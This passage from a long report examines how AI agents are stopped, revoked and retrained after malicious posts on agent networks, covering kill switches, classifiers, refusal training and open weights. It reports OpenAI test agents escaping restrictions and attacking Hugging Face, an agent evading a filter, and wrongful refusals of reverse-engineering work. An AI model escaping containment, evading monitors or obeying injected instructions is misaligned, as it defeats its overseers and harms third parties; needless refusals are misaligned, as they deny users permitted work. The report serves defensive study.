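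OpenAI has separate systems for taking down the models it serves to customers, according to Raj. Cancelling a single customer's key or account has much the same effect as Control Room has on a job. But one account may run many agents, so to stop only one of them, a developer would need each request to identify the agent that sent it.

### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, introduced its AI Kill Switch in early November 2026. CrowdStrike's customers are the companies where agents run, so the switch gives control to operators instead of model developers. In September, a CrowdStrike executive had told SiliconANGLE that the company did not yet have a kill switch, at least not in the form customers might expect.

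In a press release, CrowdStrike describes a tool that lets a company's administrator terminate an agent where it runs, keep it from restarting and cut its access to the company's network. But CrowdStrike also says that termination works first at the gateway, a server through which a company routes its traffic to AI models, and will come "soon" to the endpoint, the computer on which the agent runs.

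CrowdStrike's product page, *Falcon Guardian*, describes the switch more narrowly, as cutting off access to chosen models and providers through connected gateways. It lists stopping agents by type as "coming soon". To stop one misbehaving agent with the gateway control, a company would therefore have to block the agent's model for everything else that uses it through the same gateway.

| | Control Room | AI Kill Switch, gateway control |
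|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | OpenAI, for its own research | A company that uses CrowdStrike's product |
| What it stops | All model output for one job | Access to chosen models or providers |
| Claimed speed | At most 35 seconds after the order | "Rapidly", with no figure |
| What can keep running | The job's own code and anything it has already started | The agent's program, its outside logins and jobs already queued elsewhere |
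| How an agent could avoid it | By using a model outside Control Room | By reaching a model without passing through the gateway |

In the lamp shop, a gateway that carried all three agents' traffic could cut off both developers' models at once, which neither developer could do alone, though the scheduled emails would still go out. Most owners of OpenClaw agents don't have such a gateway, but large operators have a use for one. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Only 11 percent said they automatically block an agent that steps outside its task, while 38 percent wait for a person's approval and 24 percent only log the action.

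### The Hugging Face attack

The ability to stop an agent is useful only once someone knows the agent needs to be stopped. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke out of their restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running the agents itself, in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

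OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to July 11–13. On July 20, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and then moved to contain them. It controlled the model all these agents ran on, so it could have stopped them from planning, but by then the attack had been over for a week.

If 700 agents each take one action every 5 seconds, together they take 140 actions per second, or 4,900 in Control Room's 35 seconds. A longer delay before the order to stop does much more damage.

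| Delay | Length | Actions by 700 agents |
|---|---|---|
| From the order to the end of model output | 35 seconds | 4,900 |
| OpenAI's target for raising an alert | 30 minutes | 252,000 |
| From an alert to a manual stop, in a case from September 2026 | 2.5 hours | 1,260,000 |

Reducing Control Room's delay to zero would save 4,900 actions in this example. Raising the alert one minute earlier would save 8,400.

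In the September case, an agent in training got around a filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. But the automatic stop didn't work as expected and staff were unsure whether to end the run, so it continued for two and a half hours. A rule that stops the run whenever staff can't clear an alert in time would help more than a faster switch, which would not have resolved their uncertainty. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule, with a limit of 30 minutes, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the model use being monitored.

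Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, made a similar criticism of CrowdStrike's tool in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. He argued that it is harder to identify the right agent in time, and to prove afterwards what it did, than to stop it.

### How to check that a stop has worked

The developer can directly check its own part of the shutdown. Requests with the revoked keys and logins should return errors, and the developer's records should show no further output for the account. The developer should also look for ways around the block. Diario TI reports that OpenAI continuously searches for research jobs that bypass Control Room. A developer could likewise search its other accounts for an agent with the same memory or distinctive instructions, within the privacy limits it has promised its customers.

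The operator has to check the rest, because the developer can't see jobs waiting at a mailing service. Zhu and Wang's protocol suggests an order that is useful even where services don't support it fully:

1. Block the agent's permissions before looking for remaining work. Otherwise the agent can create a new job in a place that the operator has just checked.
2. Ask each service for pending jobs, reservations, timers and valid logins, including any the agent gave to sub-agents.
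3. Follow each delegated task to its recipient and find out whether it finished, failed or is still waiting.
4. Try a harmless action with each old credential. The service should refuse it.
5. Restart the agent's computer and watch for at least one full cycle of every known timer. An OpenClaw agent's heartbeat is frequent, but other jobs may run only once a day or once a month.

If the mailing service confirms that nothing is waiting but the supplier doesn't answer, the lamp shop's owner should treat the stop as unconfirmed and phone the supplier before midnight. An agent's silence on Moltbook is even weaker evidence that it has stopped, since a working agent may visit many times without posting.

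An operator can also test its stop procedure in advance. It can have the agent schedule a harmless email to the operator's own address, then order a full stop before the email is due. If the email still arrives, the procedure has missed at least one queue.

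## Retraining the model to refuse

If thousands of agents on the same model follow the same kind of malicious post, stopping them one at a time achieves little. The developer can instead try refusal training, which makes the model decline certain requests. This usually takes weeks, so a developer would normally start with faster measures outside the model. Either way, the developer first has to decide exactly what the model should refuse.

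### Three possible rules

A developer could forbid its model from joining agent networks, obeying instructions from unknown agents, or passing those instructions on. Any of these rules could have prevented some harm on Moltbook, but they would affect ordinary work very differently. Suppose the lamp shop's customer-service agent is negotiating with a supplier's agent over twelve broken lamps. The supplier's agent asks for photographs of the damage, and later for the shop's customer list.

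| Situation | No joining networks | No obeying unknown agents | No passing instructions on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's agent asks for photographs | No effect, unless two firms' agents count as a network | Blocks a reasonable request if the rule is strict | No effect |
| The supplier's agent asks for the customer list | No effect | Blocks the disclosure | No effect |
| The supplier's agent wants the shop's warehouse agent to repack the lamps | No effect | Blocks the repacking if the rule is strict | Blocks a useful message if the rule is strict |
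| A research agent wants to post results on a scientific platform for agents | Blocks the post | No effect | No effect |
| An agent quotes a malicious post to warn others | Blocks a warning on the network itself | No effect | Blocks the warning unless quotations are exempt |
| A Moltbook post tells readers to install a skill and repost the message | Blocks the visit | Blocks the installation | Blocks the repost |

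The rule against joining agent networks overrides owners who have asked their agents to join. It is also hard to teach, because training data can't identify networks that open after training. A filter that checks tool calls against a list of known network addresses would enforce the rule better, since staff can update the list within an hour.

The rule against obeying unknown agents is closer to the actual harm, but if it is too strict, the shop's agent can't send the photographs and the negotiation ends. The developer has to teach the model to distinguish information from permission. The agent may send the photographs because its owner wants the lamps replaced and the photographs will help. The owner's task doesn't require handing over the customer list, and the supplier's agent can't authorise it.

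Teaching agents not to pass on instructions limits how far a malicious post spreads. Suppose *k* agents read each copy of the post, a fraction *o* of them obey it, and a fraction *f* of those repost it. Each copy then leads to an average of *R* = *k* × *o* × *f* new copies. With 20 readers, 10 percent obeying and 80 percent of those reposting, *R* is 1.6, so 100 copies lead to 160 more, and those to 256. If training halves either fraction, *R* falls to 0.8 and the post dies out. Halving the fraction that obey also halves the number of agents harmed by each copy, so a developer that can teach only one rule should teach agents not to obey such posts rather than not to repost them.

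A workable target might be for the model to refuse other agents' requests to act outside its owner's task, and to refuse to send other agents text meant to make them act outside theirs. This allows the photographs, the repacking, the research post and the warning. It applies to all agents, not just unknown ones, because a model can't check who runs another agent, and even a familiar supplier's agent may have followed a malicious post.

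### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models about other agents

Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the conduct Anthropic wants. It defines Claude's "principals" as Anthropic, operators and users, and Claude should give weight to their instructions. Claude doesn't have to follow the instructions of another party's agent, such as one negotiating with Claude on behalf of a different person. Claude should be courteous if the other agent is, and may treat an agent with ill intent with suspicion. Claude should treat instructions in a document or tool result as information.

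Sub-agents are a weak point in this scheme. When one Claude agent directs others, it acts as their operator or user, so they should normally follow its instructions. If a malicious post has deceived the directing agent, the sub-agents receive the attacker's instructions from a source they should normally follow.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from the customer who builds on the model, then those from the end user. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless an instruction that has authority gives them some. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent should fill in details a task leaves open while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

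OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi compared the versions and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. The new text includes an instruction not to get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, and lists manipulation by third parties as a separate risk. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also added guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. Control of side effects became a user-level principle, which users can override.

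Both companies have therefore chosen a version of the rule against obeying. Anthropic's guidance on other parties' agents and OpenAI's ranking don't address whether an agent may join a network, and neither thezvi nor Infobae lists a rule about joining one among the 2026 changes.

An agent joins Moltbook after its owner tells it to follow skill.md. Under OpenAI's ranking, the owner may then have delegated authority to Moltbook's files, including a checklist that the platform can rewrite at any time. The ranking also depends on the agent framework, which labels each message as coming from a user or a tool. If the framework pastes a Moltbook post into a user message without marking it as a quotation, the post gains the user's authority.

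Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. It makes an exception where mistakes would be very harmful or where flexibility would encourage manipulation. Malicious posts seem to fit this exception, since an attacker can try hundreds of arguments on thousands of agents. But Anthropic warns that training a narrow behaviour can change how a model behaves in general. A model trained to turn away unfamiliar agents might become less helpful to people too.

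Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models fall short. OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the October text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### Four ways to change what a model refuses

The times in this table are rough estimates, and they depend mainly on how much testing the developer does.

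| Method | Time to release | What it can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Hours | Name a site or describe a behaviour the model already understands | The model may ignore them, and the operator's instructions may pull the other way |
| Separate classifier | Days to weeks | Block requests, outputs and tool calls that resemble known attacks | The model itself learns nothing; the classifier can miss harm spread over several innocent-looking steps |
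| Further fine-tuning | Weeks | Teach a habit, including what to do instead | Other behaviour may get worse, and older snapshots stay the same |
| New model version | Months | Improve the model's judgement in unfamiliar cases | Many other behaviours change, so operators need to retest their products |

### Added instructions

A developer can add a paragraph to the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before a conversation. The developer writes this prompt for its own products. For customers who call the model from their own software, OpenAI reserves the right to insert system messages that the customers may not see.

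In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how much such text helps. They gave six models simulated tools for regulated work, such as managing clinical trials and school records, and tried to get each model to misuse them. One version of the system prompt instructed the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and another encouraged it to call tools freely. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

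| Model | No added text | Safety text | Text encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

The safety text helped every model, but the results suggest that an operator could weaken its effect by asking for more tool use. DeepSeek's odd result arose mostly because it called fewer tools when encouraged to use them. Claude's high score has a similar explanation, since without added text it called no tools in 74 percent of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, the six models stayed safe only 11 to 24 percent of the time. These tests date from February 2026, so newer models may do better.

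Cartagena and Teixeira also tried blocking forbidden calls as they happened. The models attempted about as many as before, although less private data reached their answers. A developer that blocks a malicious call should therefore expect the agent to attempt similar calls later.

### Classifiers

Anthropic added a classifier when it brought back Claude Fable 5. To build one against malicious posts, a developer would take these steps:

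1. Write down what counts as harmful, along with the most similar harmless cases.
2. Collect known attacks and have a language model generate many variations.
3. Train the classifier to separate these attacks from ordinary traffic.
4. Run it on live traffic without blocking anything, and set a threshold that would stop few harmless requests.
5. Switch on blocking, and retrain the classifier when new attacks appear.

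Peng and colleagues tested a fast form of this cycle in *Rapid Response* in 2024. After seeing one example of each attack strategy, their best classifier reduced the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of unfamiliar variants by a factor of more than 15.

Developers later made classifiers a permanent layer. In early 2025, Anthropic published tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about dangerous weapons. In an automated test, the classifiers reduced the success rate of attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also refused an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and required 23.7 percent more computation. In January 2026, Anthropic described a design that requires less computation. It checks every exchange using the model's internal activity and sends only suspicious ones to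 a stronger classifier. This design refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

Anthropic reported these figures itself. A classifier for malicious posts would probably make more mistakes, because few customers have an innocent reason to ask for detailed weapon instructions, whereas companies' agents send one another legitimate requests all day.

### Whether refusals learned in chat carry over to tools

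Developers have taught models to refuse mainly through written answers, but a model can refuse in writing and still call the tool. Gupta, Saha and colleagues studied this in *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), using 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request in three forms: a plain chat question, a request with tools available, and a request with tools and added pressure to comply. A program then checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data.

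The five open-weight models in the study refused 44 to 76 percent of the harmful requests in chat. When given the same requests with tools and no added pressure, the models made unsafe calls for 10 to 52 percent of the requests they had refused in chat. Part of this gap may come from the wording, since the tool versions named particular tools. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, 10 percent, but it made tool calls for only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

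Cartagena and Teixeira found that models sometimes refused in writing and also made a forbidden call in the same run. This happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs even with the safety text. With the text encouraging tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused in writing. Some of these models may have retrieved private data and then decided not to share it. That would limit the damage from a search, but refusing after a payment doesn't reverse it.

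Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models and found a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented 13 to 90 percent of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped calling tools. Strengthening it enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also suppressed harmless tool use or spoiled the output.

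In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether retraining works better than warnings. They gave seven small open-weight models a tool for fetching web pages and asked each model to use a given page for a harmful purpose. Warnings in the system prompt or the tool's description reduced fetching by an average of 14.2 percentage points in the six models with complete results. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. The training examples contained no tool calls.

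In three of the models, the rate of page fetches for harmful requests then fell, by 61.5 percentage points for Mistral Nemo, 54.8 for Hermes 3 and 19.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. All three still fetched the page for at least 94.9 percent of harmless requests. Of the other four models, Llama 3.2 3B's fetch rate for harmless requests fell to 80.7 percent, Granite and Mistral 7B stopped fetching pages for harmless requests, and Qwen produced repeated fragments of tool calls.

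Written refusals can therefore carry over to tool use, but a developer can't count on it. This was a pilot with one training run per model. The models' only tool was for reading web pages, so the pilot doesn't show how the training would affect an agent that can send email or spend money.

### Training on actions

Fine-tuning for agents should therefore include the actions themselves. A developer could teach the target rule as follows:

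1. Write pairs of transcripts that differ in what the other agent requests. In one, the supplier's agent asks for photographs, and in the other it asks for the customer list.
2. Add the correct next step to each, including the tool call. The agent sends the photographs, or declines to send the list and continues the negotiation.
3. Fine-tune the model on these transcripts together with many ordinary tool tasks, so that it doesn't learn to avoid tools.
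4. Let the model act in a simulated network, and reward it for finishing its owner's task without harmful actions.
5. Test it on attacks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data, and count both kinds of mistake.
6. Release the result as a new snapshot.

The paired transcripts follow from another result by Nawal and colleagues, who replaced parts of harmful requests with neutral wording. Replacing the requested action changed how often the models fetched a page by 19 points on average, compared with 8 points for replacing the topic. Training that varies only the topic could therefore miss the part of the request that matters most.

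Fine-tuning can't teach a model which sites are malicious today or who controls another agent. An attacker may also find wording that the training didn't cover. With an open-weight model, anyone can train the refusals away.

The developer has more options when training a new model version, because it can include these examples throughout training and combine them with better general reasoning. But if the new version handles malicious posts better, the developer may not be able to tell whether the examples or the better reasoning caused the improvement.

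### Wrongful refusals

A person who is wrongly refused in a chat can rephrase the question, but an agent working overnight may stop until morning. Agents also call the model far more often than people do. If an agent makes 200 calls a day and each has a 0.38 percent chance of a wrongful refusal, it will get at least one on 53 percent of days. At 0.05 percent, the figure is about 10 percent. These figures assume that refusals occur independently, but in practice they cluster in certain kinds of work, so most agents would get fewer and a security researcher's agent would get many more.

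Nawal and colleagues tested seven models on protective and educational tasks about dangerous subjects. Six fetched the page for at least 99.7 percent of these tasks, but Mistral 7B did so for only 33.4 percent. Mistral 7B also called the tool for few harmful requests, so a developer that looked only at harmful calls would have considered it the safest model.

### The reverse-engineering restrictions

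In autumn 2026, many people were using AI models to work out how existing software and devices function. A popular tool, Reverse Engineer Anything, helped them replace the software on electronics they owned. Users then began to report that Claude refused such work, as described in *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* from Tom's Hardware. The refusals also affected game developers working on their own projects.

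According to these users, Anthropic gave Claude a written rule against recreating specific existing games. The rule reportedly allowed original games and games based on the user's own designs. Tom's Hardware suggested the rule was a response to a surge in cloned games, including scams in which people threatened to finish and release a developer's game first. If so, the rule mainly protected copyright and had little to do with preventing dangerous behaviour.

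The reported exception for a user's own designs should have protected the game developers, but a model can't easily tell whether the person asking owns a game, just as it can't tell whether a message comes from the supplier's agent. Rules that depend on such facts will make models refuse legitimate requests unless users can prove those facts.

OpenAI's customers had similar trouble with Codex. Koebler (2026), in *Reverse Engineer Anything*, reports that one user who had reverse-engineered Samsung televisions lost their account for "cyber abuse". Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote that OpenAI does not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and that the blocks were mostly accidents, which it was fixing. Koebler took the restrictions as evidence that large AI companies protect other large companies. Gogineni's explanation is more plausible for Codex, because reverse engineering a television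 can look much like preparing to attack one.

Some of these users told Koebler they were moving to other models to avoid such blocks. If wrongful refusals drive away harmless customers, the developer also can no longer see what those customers' agents do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Retraining can also cause side effects unrelated to refusal. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later said that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that together these changes had probably weakened the training that limited flattery.

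The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. On the night of April 27, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

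A developer that trains a model to distrust other agents could make a similar mistake. The model might start ignoring correct reports from its own sub-agents, and a test containing only malicious posts would not reveal this. The developer should keep the previous version ready, as OpenAI did. But rolling back a safety update restores the original danger, so the developer would need a classifier or added instructions in the meantime.

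### Why an update reaches operators unevenly

Operators receive new refusals automatically if they request the model by a general name, which always leads to the latest version. They can instead request a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version of the model. In that case they keep the old behaviour until they change the setting or the developer retires the snapshot.

Operators have good reasons to stay on an old snapshot. A hospital may have spent months testing it, and a new version can be worse, as the GPT-4o update was. Developers usually give notice before retiring a model so that customers have time to test its replacement. Anthropic's published policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice.

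The same company's products also switch models on different dates. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5.5 to leave ChatGPT in October 2026 but kept it in the API, the interface that other programs use. ChatGPT users would therefore move to a newer model with whatever refusals it had learned, while an OpenClaw agent set to use GPT-5.5 through an API key would stay on the old model. Cloud hosts add further delay if they install new snapshots later than the developer does.

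Suppose a developer releases a snapshot that reduces the share of agents obeying a malicious post from 10 to 2 percent, but 60 percent of the developer's traffic stays on old snapshots. Across all traffic, the share that obeys falls only to 6.8 percent. With the earlier figures of 20 readers per copy and an 80 percent repost rate, the post still spreads.

| Traffic on old snapshots | Agents that obey | New copies per copy (*R*) |
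|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1.60 |
| 60% | 6.8% | 1.09 |
| 30% | 4.4% | 0.70 |
| 0% | 2% | 0.32 |

*R* falls below 1 when less than about 53 percent of traffic uses old snapshots. This calculation assumes that every agent on the network runs on this developer's models and produces the same amount of traffic. If half of the agents ran on other companies' models and still obeyed 10 percent of the time, *R* would be about 1.34 with 60 percent of this developer's traffic on old snapshots.

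A classifier can cover every snapshot at once because it runs separately from the model. If it blocked half of the harmful actions on all of them, *R* would fall from 1.60 to 0.80 before any operator upgraded. The developer could then retire the old snapshots on the normal schedule while operators tested the new one.

Retiring the old snapshots immediately would be faster, but it could break products that people depend on. It might also fail to protect the agents, because requests for a retired snapshot usually return an error, and OpenClaw may then switch to a fallback model from another company. The developer could redirect those requests to its new snapshot. The agents would then keep working and gain the new refusals, but they would be running on a model their operators had never tested.

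## Reaching models the developer does not host

The measures described so far work best when an agent's requests go to the developer's own servers. Many agents instead use the model through a cloud host or reseller, and some organisations keep a copy on their own servers. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it. In all these cases, someone else holds controls that the developer would otherwise have.

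| Arrangement | Who sees the prompts | Who can suspend one user | Who can replace the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Usually the host | The host | The host, with a version from the developer | Withdraw the model from the host, or ask it to suspend a user |
| Reseller or router | The reseller and whoever runs the model | The reseller | The reseller, by sending requests to another model | Close the reseller's whole account |
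| Customer's closed servers | The customer | The customer | The customer, with a version from the developer | Enforce the contract, or decline to supply new versions |
| Downloaded weights | The operator, or a hosting company the operator pays | The hosting company, if there is one | The operator | Enforce the licence, or ask others to remove copies |

### Cloud hosts

Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry sell access to models from several developers. The host usually runs a copy of the model in its own data centres and keeps the accounts and logs, so a developer that receives a complaint about a harmful agent has to ask the host whose agent it is. Some models run on the developer's servers instead, and the host only handles the sale. A developer should therefore find out early whose servers run the model.

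Withdrawing a model completely works fairly well even when another company hosts it. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, customers of the cloud hosts lost access too. A narrower restriction is harder to apply. A classifier on the developer's servers does not screen requests that go to the host's servers, so the host has to install it as well.

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to take particular care when a partner holds the weights. A contract with a cloud host should specify how quickly the host must act on a report, whether it may tell the developer who the customer is, and whether the host or the developer runs the filters. If the contract sets no deadline, a harmful agent can keep running while the two companies discuss whether it broke the rules.

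Unlike any single developer, a host can also see when an agent that has lost access to one company's model switches to another model on the same account, and it can suspend the account's access to both. Ansari cites a proposal by Heim and co-authors that computing providers act as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers for advanced AI. But hosts earn money from the use they would have to stop, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also train their own models.

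### Resellers and routers

A router forwards each request to one of several developers' models, often choosing by price or availability. Like a reseller, it may send all its customers' prompts through one account, so a developer that closes the account cuts off every customer.

The developer can avoid this by requiring the reseller to attach a random label for each customer to every request. The developer could then block one label, while only the reseller would know which customer it belonged to. A dishonest reseller could give a banned customer a new label, so the developer would need to keep looking for the same behaviour under other labels. Some services, such as OpenCode Console, let customers supply their own keys. The developer can then cancel one customer's key without affecting the rest.

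Resellers can also put customers at risk by swapping one model for another without telling them. Ansari lists lying about which model is running as one of the threats from companies that deploy models. An operator who tested one model against malicious posts might pay for that model but get a cheaper one that follows the instructions in such posts.

Routers also weaken revocation, because they are designed to send a failed request to another company's model. In the earlier hypothetical network, 60 percent of the agents that lost their model switched to another. Among agents that use a router, the share would probably be much closer to 100 percent.

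### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

Some customers run a model on servers the developer can't reach. The best-documented example is Claude at the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Since March 2025, the department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic refused to let the department use it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk.

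The Pentagon argued, among other things, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. In a March 2 memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company might "attempt to disable" the model or change its behaviour during military operations. Anthropic replied in an April 22 filing to a federal appeals court in Washington that it couldn't manipulate Claude in classified networks, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company denied having any visibility into the deployed model or any "kill switch" for it.

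The fullest account comes from a parallel case in California, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court accepted these facts in its ruling of August 27:

- Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it provides the model to the department or its main contractor. It can't "access, alter, or shut down" the model afterwards.
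- Anthropic can't read the department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor can't block anything.
- The deployed model doesn't change on its own. To change it, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the department test before anyone uses it.
- The usage policy is "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical way to enforce.

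Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that it lacked control, because its case partly depended on that. But the government had the model on its own networks and every reason to look for a back door, and it produced no evidence of one. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from the claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

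These facts apply to the Pentagon's systems, not to every deployment of Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. If Anthropic learned that a malicious post could take over Claude, it could add a classifier to its own service within days or weeks. Updating the Pentagon's systems would require training a new model and waiting for two rounds of testing. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so an agent there is unlikely to read Moltbook. A company that runs a model on its own servers but lets its agents browse the web would have the same slow updates without the protection of a separate network.

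### How quickly a customer can remove a model

On closed servers, only the customer can stop the model, and how long that takes depends on how much of the customer's work relies on it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes federal agencies' responses to Trump's order, which give some idea of the range. The Office of Personnel Management announced that it had blocked access to Claude with immediate effect. The order came on a Friday, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security's leaders asked for firewall blocks to keep staff from reaching Anthropic's tools.

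The Pentagon gave its own departments 180 days to comply with the ban and extended it to contractors, some of which had built Claude into their products or used it to create them. The agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work it funded that used an Anthropic model, so each team had to find out whether its work did. These agencies were following a political order rather than responding to dangerous agents, but an organisation that had to stop using a model for safety reasons would face the same search. It could save weeks by keeping a list of every product and supplier that uses the model.

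### Refusals delivered with the model

A developer can still influence a model on closed servers through the refusals it trains in before delivery, because these remain part of the model. They became a legal liability for Anthropic. On September 25, 2026, the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a different law from the one in the California case. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted the restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude as manipulation of the product's design. The law didn't require a bad motive, since the majority wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

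The Pentagon may therefore exclude a supplier because of its model's refusals, which are among the few safeguards that still work on a server the developer can't reach. A developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to deliver a model that refuses less often.

The ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed decisions that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

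### Why nobody can recall open weights

Every operator of an open-weight model has what the Pentagon had, a copy the developer can't reach. The weights are an ordinary file that anyone can copy, and each copy works without an API key or a connection to the developer. The developer doesn't know how many copies exist, so it could never confirm that all of them had been deleted. It could publish the model with software that checks for permission before each run, but operators could load the weights with software that doesn't.

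Refusals don't hold reliably either. They depend on the same weights as the rest of the model's behaviour, and anyone who has those weights can change them with further training, which takes far less data and computing power than building the model. Such training can make a model refuse less or more. Nawal and colleagues needed only 160 examples to make some small models refuse more.

A classifier that runs outside the model doesn't come with the weights, so on a private computer the operator decides whether to have one.

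### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single capability score. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. In October 2025, it had put the average gap at three months, or about 7 points. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored slightly lower at 150, while GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored much higher at 158.2. These scores are uncertain, and Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3.

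The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. An older finding, from August 2025, is that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year or less.

A developer can use these lags to estimate how long revoking access keeps a capability out of reach. If open models lag by *L* months and the developer's model is *t* months old when it revokes access, a comparable open model should appear about *L* − *t* months later.

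| What the operator needs | Lag | Wait if the model is 1 month old | 3 months old | 6 months old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | None |
| Cybersecurity skill | 6–7 months | 5–6 months | 3–4 months | Up to 1 month |
| A model that runs on a home graphics card | Up to 12 months | Up to 11 months | Up to 9 months | Up to 6 months |

These are averages, and the lag depends on the measure. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Revoking access to a developer's newest model therefore takes away more than revoking access to one from a few months earlier.

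Most agents on a network don't need the newest model. Open models can already read a forum, write comments and install skills, so an operator who needs only these abilities can switch to one as soon as a developer revokes access. Revocation causes a meaningful delay when the harm depends on a rare ability that open models don't yet have, such as finding unknown flaws in software. It also helps when operators don't bother to switch, or when only the developer's own model has the fault.

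### Open models as agents

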